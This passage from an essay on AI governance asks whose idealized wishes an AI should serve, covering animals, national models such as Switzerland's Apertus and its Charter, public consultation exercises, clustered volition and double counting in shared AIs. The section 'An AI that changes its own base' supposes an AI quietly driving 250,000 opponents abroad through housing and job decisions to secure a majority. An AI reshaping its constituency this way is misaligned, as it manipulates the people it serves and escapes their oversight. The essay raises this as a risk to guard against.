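Yudkowsky would leave these choices to the idealized wishes of humanity as a whole. Parents and guardians already make similar choices for people who cannot choose for themselves. Nina's place in the base would be secure, but other people would partly determine what counted as her wishes.

### Should the base include animals?

If an AI can supply the understanding that a baby lacks, it could perhaps do the same for a chimpanzee. Bauböck accepts duties to care for animals but does not regard them as citizens, because he thinks only humans live in bounded political communities that last across generations. This reason is much weaker when one AI shapes the future of every species, since a pig's well-being would depend on the AI just as Steve's would.

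Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out at the start. Including them might make a mistake permanent, whereas humans' idealized wishes would protect animals anyway if protecting them turned out to be right. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be bizarre or terrible. And people who care little about animals may think it unfair to give animals a share of control, so those who do care should have to use some of their own influence to protect them.

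Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally support a base of only the AI's builders. Advocates of a wider base make the same point by imagining a base of only men. Nobody would think it acceptable to tell women that men's idealized wishes would protect them if they deserved it. The argument therefore rests mainly on the third reason, fairness among the people whose cooperation the project needs. Animals cannot withdraw support or get angry at being left out, but neither can babies, whom Arbital includes.

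Much depends on how well idealized humans would treat animals. Arbital suggests they would treat them well, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, and a small minority with strong feelings might be enough to prevent it. Advocates of a wider base point to factory farming, in which humans already cause immense suffering for small benefits. They also worry that an AI serving only humans might spread wild animals to other planets or create huge numbers of digital minds that could suffer.

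These are good reasons to protect animals, but giving animals equal weight in the base would be a strange way to do it. Chickens outnumber people by at least three to one, so the future could depend on what an AI thought an idealized chicken would want. That question may not have an answer, and we can be much more confident that a chicken suffers in a cramped cage.

The all-affected principle therefore suits animals better. An AI could have a direct duty to consider their suffering, whatever humans' idealized wishes turned out to be, without extrapolating wishes for the animals themselves. People would have to agree on this duty before the AI started, and Yudkowsky would probably object that they were imposing their own values on the future. But leaving animals' fate entirely to human wishes also imposes a view about how much animals matter.

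## Could it decide whose values a community's own AI serves?

The stakeholder principle assumes many polities, so it should suit a world where each country or city has its own AI better than one where a single AI rules everyone. Several countries have begun building national models. These mostly answer questions and draft text, and are far less powerful than the AI Yudkowsky imagined, but their developers already have to decide whose values to build in.

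More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it by investing in their own computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) describes "sovereign" language models as ones that domestic institutions build, using local data and expertise, to reflect a country's language and culture. Examples include HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, and Amália, an open model for European Portuguese that Portugal launched in mid-2026, as Jungco (2026) reports in *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*.

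*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* holds that people live by their own culture's "thick and particularistic morality". If so, a community's AI would have more definite values to work from than an AI for everyone, which is an argument for setting values at the community level. But a polity may contain several cultures, as Switzerland does, and the stakeholder principle selects people who depend on the same institutions, however much they disagree.

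A model built locally may not reflect local people's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values, although Beijing has told developers to follow "socialist core values". This may be because the models learn mostly from English text. The chipmaker Nvidia promotes sovereign AI as a way to codify a country's culture and history, but *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that such promises can disguise exploitative data work.

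### The Swiss AI Charter

Switzerland's national AI model, Apertus, came out in September 2025. Its developers, at two universities and the national supercomputing centre, wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of eleven articles that draws on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and a university laboratory. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed with each article, according to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025).

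This is weak evidence that the Charter captures Swiss values in particular, because people almost anywhere would agree that a chatbot should be accurate, polite and harmless. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first in importance, and ranked collective decision-making, one of the more distinctively Swiss articles, relatively low. The survey also tested a text that the developers had already written. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, still described the Charter in April 2026 as "our current view" of how AI models ought to behave, in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*. The developers plan to open it to wider participation.

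The Charter did affect the model. The developers collected about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects and had another AI model, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the Charter. They then trained Apertus to prefer the higher-scoring answers. Swiss residents had approved the Charter, but the Chinese model's scores determined how it shaped Apertus.

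The survey's only stated condition was residence. Foreigners living in Switzerland, who make up more than a quarter of the population, could therefore take part, but the roughly 800,000 Swiss citizens abroad could not. In Swiss federal elections, citizens abroad can vote and foreign residents cannot.

### Other ways of asking the public

In November 2025 the university EPFL held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered a questionnaire and 177 of them were willing and available to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics. Most members were Swiss nationals, but the organizers did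 not require citizenship, and the address list did not include citizens living abroad.

The assembly made 20 policy proposals, including one for a federal AI office, but did not change any model. Its sampling was far better than the Charter survey's, even though only one in forty of the people invited was available. Switzerland therefore used the weaker method for the Charter, the document that shaped Apertus.

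OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each participant ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the rules, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

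An earlier American exercise gave the public more influence. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues worked with the AI company Anthropic to train a model on principles from the public. Anthropic says that participants could propose principles and vote on other people's, and that the organizers combined the results into a "constitution" for training. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

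Some American writers want to use such methods for the government's own AI. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* suggests that the government favour models whose decisions and reasoning most resemble those of a representative public panel. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that about 100 randomly selected citizens choose a few constitutions, and that companies have to adopt one to win federal contracts. If "citizens" means nationals, a Mexican nurse who has worked in Chicago for twenty years could not take part, even though the government's AI might one day handle her tax return.

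### Whom the stakeholder principle would include

A city's AI should serve everyone who lives there, so Katharina and Amadou would both be in the base of an AI for Florence. The base of a national AI should contain the country's resident citizens, including children, and its long-term foreign residents, but not a student on a one-year exchange. The best reason to make immigrants apply for citizenship is that citizenship can bring lifelong duties. Being in an AI's base brings none, so Italy could include Amadou automatically. Italy could choose whether to include Italians who have emigrated, just as it can choose whether to let them vote, but it should leave out emigrants' great-grandchildren who have never lived in Italy.

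By this standard, residence was a reasonable rule for the Swiss exercises, although it let in people who had just arrived. The American proposal would be too narrow if it excluded settled foreigners. OpenAI's exercise is harder to judge because ChatGPT's users are customers who can switch to another company, not members of a polity. The principle therefore gives none of them a claim to membership. OpenAI should still consider how its product affects them, and a survey is one way to find out.

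Companies would also struggle to apply a membership rule. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to some of its models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Checking how long someone has lived in a country would be even harder. States and cities already keep residence records, so a public body is better placed to draw up the base.

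### Two communities that share an AI

If Austria included its emigrants, Katharina could be in the bases of both an Austrian and an Italian AI. This causes no trouble while the two AIs are separate, because each counts her once. But suppose community A has 5 million members, community B has 10 million, and 1 million people belong to both. If A and B build a joint AI to manage a shared river and add their two lists together, its base will have 15 million entries for 14 million people, because those who belong to both communities are counted twice.

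| | People | Entries in the combined lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Members of A only | 4 million | 4 million |
| Members of B only | 9 million | 9 million |
| Members of both | 1 million | 2 million |
| Total | 14 million | 15 million |

The extra million entries could change what the AI does, just as double votes can change a joint decision in the European Union. Suppose all the dual members want a new dam, as do 5.8 million of the 13 million people who belong to only one community. The combined lists then have 7.8 million entries in favour and 7.2 million against. Counting each person once gives 6.8 million in favour and 7.2 million against, so the AI should not build the dam.

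The communities could correct the count by deleting one of each dual member's two entries or by giving both half weight. Either way, the total falls to 14 million. This is fair to dual members because someone who depends on both communities has only one set of idealized wishes, which already reflects her stake in each. A second entry would give her more weight without adding information about what she wants.

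The correction has drawbacks. A and B would have to compare their membership records, which could expose people who have kept a second citizenship secret from a government that forbids it. If they deleted the duplicates from A's list, A's share of the base would fall from 33 to 29 per cent. Giving the duplicates half weight instead would leave it at 32 per cent, which is better if the communities care about their shares.

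Neither method protects A from being outnumbered, because the 9 million people who belong only to B could outweigh everyone in A. The joint AI should therefore handle only the river, and each community should keep control of its own schools and taxes. A and B could also require each community to approve big decisions separately, but then people who belong to both would again be counted twice. A and B cannot fully guarantee both equal weight for every person and an equal say for each community.

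### Clustered volition

Another way to divide humanity is by what people think. In *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* (2022), the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Sołoducha proposed a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition" for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines. He started from CEV but doubted that people would trust one morality for the whole world, so he wanted machines to follow the moral preferences of a cultural region.

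He took his regions from an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers used respondents' locations to identify their countries, then grouped 130 countries with similar answers into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. People in the Eastern cluster, for example, were less inclined to save the young over the old.

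Sołoducha's proposal keeps little of Yudkowsky's. It treats extrapolation as a statistical generalization from survey answers, so the machines would follow opinions people already hold rather than their idealized wishes. Those answers may also be unreliable. Sołoducha reports a criticism that the experiment forced people to choose between, say, a man and a woman, and that nearly everyone treated both equally when another survey let them.

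The clusters are also a poor substitute for polities. Japan and Saudi Arabia are both in the Eastern cluster, but their people share no government and have little say in each other's future. Under the stakeholder principle, someone in Tokyo has a claim to shape Japan's traffic rules because she lives with the results, whether or not her opinions are typical of the region.

Sołoducha raises what he calls the reference cluster problem, which is whether a car that takes a traveller into another region should follow her values or those of the people who live there. He asked 34 students, who split almost evenly. About half preferred to set the values at the country level, and the rest chose the continent, city or province. He concluded that unless the law decides, manufacturers should make cars able to follow either set of values.

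The stakeholder principle favours the residents, because Katharina and Amadou walk beside Florence's traffic every day, while a visitor from Osaka will leave on Sunday. The residents should help decide how cars behave there, and a passenger should not be able to replace their rules with her own. But the visitor is subject to those rules during her stay, so they must protect her life as much as anyone else's.

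### People outside the base

In the river example, A might instead put its own AI in charge of a dam upstream from B. In a dry summer, A's members want a full reservoir, and the AI holds back the water that B's farmers need. The million people who belong to both communities make up a fifth of A's base, so the AI would give B's interests some weight. But the 9 million who belong only to B would not be in the base.

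A would no longer govern itself if it added everyone its AI affects to the base. Bauböck's theory instead leaves the base unchanged and protects outsiders by other rules. The all-affected principle requires A to take the farmers' interests into account. Compossibility also limits what A may do, because B cannot govern itself if A can cut off its water. A treaty could therefore set a minimum flow that the AI must maintain whatever A's members want. B would also need a way to enforce the treaty, such as a joint commission that could overrule the AI.

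Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) run into this problem in *Living constitutions*, where they propose a constitution for a Danish national model. They want it to express the values of Danish society, but they also hold that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them. For a model that helps Danes with their tax forms, the people affected and the members of Danish society are nearly the same. But a Danish AI that managed fishing in the North Sea would also affect Norwegian crews. Denmark could give the crews a hearing and a right of appeal without making them co-authors of its constitution.

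People abroad who only use a national model have a weaker complaint. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. A clinic in Nairobi that downloads the model can keep its copy and retrain it, so later decisions in Switzerland need not affect the clinic. A clinic that relied on a server in Zurich would be more exposed and should at least be warned of changes, but its patients would still not depend on Switzerland's self-government.

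### An AI that changes its own base

A powerful AI could change the facts that determine who has a stake. Imagine that 2.4 million members of A support its AI's plan for the economy and 2.6 million oppose it. The AI also runs housing and job placement, and over ten years 250,000 opponents move abroad because they cannot find homes or work. If the base contains only residents, the plan now has a majority of 2.4 million to 2.35 million. The AI could produce this result without aiming at it. An AI that tried to satisfy as many of its members as possible could find that helping dissatisfied members leave was easier than helping them stay.

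Governments have done the same thing deliberately, which is one of Bauböck's reasons for giving people citizenship for life. A national AI should likewise keep emigrants in its base, at least when its own decisions drove them out, as Bosnia's refugees could vote after the war. This would keep the 250,000 opponents in the count. A qualifying period for newcomers would make it harder for the AI to attract supporters quickly.

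Cities are more vulnerable because people stop being members when they move out, so a city should not let the same AI allocate housing and work out what residents want. In either case, an independent registrar should decide who counts as a member, since an AI that kept its own membership list could change it even if nobody moved.

The Swiss Charter addresses a related danger in its article on human agency. Under that article, people must keep ultimate control, the AI must not seek power, and its answers should prevent unhealthy dependence. These rules are sensible for a chatbot, but it isn't clear that they would stop an AI from changing a population through thousands of separate housing decisions, each of which an official had approved.

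### A base that ages

A could prevent such changes by fixing its base on the day the AI starts. But suppose that 2 per cent of A's members die or leave for good each year, and that the same number are born or settle there. If the deaths and departures are random, after twenty years about a third of A's 5 million members will be outside the base, and the AI will still serve the wishes of an equal number of people who have died or left. Most of those it leaves out will be young people or immigrants.

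The list of members should add children at birth and immigrants once they have lived in the community long enough, and remove people who die or whose stake has lapsed. The AI would also need to work out its members' wishes again at regular intervals. Developers often replace their models (Apertus, for example, had reached version 1.5 within a year), and they could do this with each new version.

Written values also become outdated, so Beltoft and colleagues would have a committee of developers and citizens review a model's constitution regularly. They would mark a provision as contested if people still disagreed about it after discussion, and record the minority's version beside the main one. They would mark some other questions, such as those where the laws of two countries conflict, as underdetermined and leave them for later. Recording minority versions would help people who joined the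 community later, because they could see what earlier members had disputed and reopen it.

Regular revision also gives malicious people repeated chances to capture the process. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens proposing provisions to a committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens. A run succeeded if at least 90 per cent of the provisions in the constitution were harmless. Even when 55 per cent of citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95 per cent of runs succeeded.

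That result depends on every developer being well-intentioned, and the simulation did not test malicious developers. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious and the committee had no developers, almost everything in the constitution was harmful. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats solved this, but citizens would then have little power over an AI that is supposed to serve them. Developers' work on the model does not give them a larger stake than other members, so it would be better to fill most seats by lot from the whole base and use fixed rights to protect people from a malicious majority.
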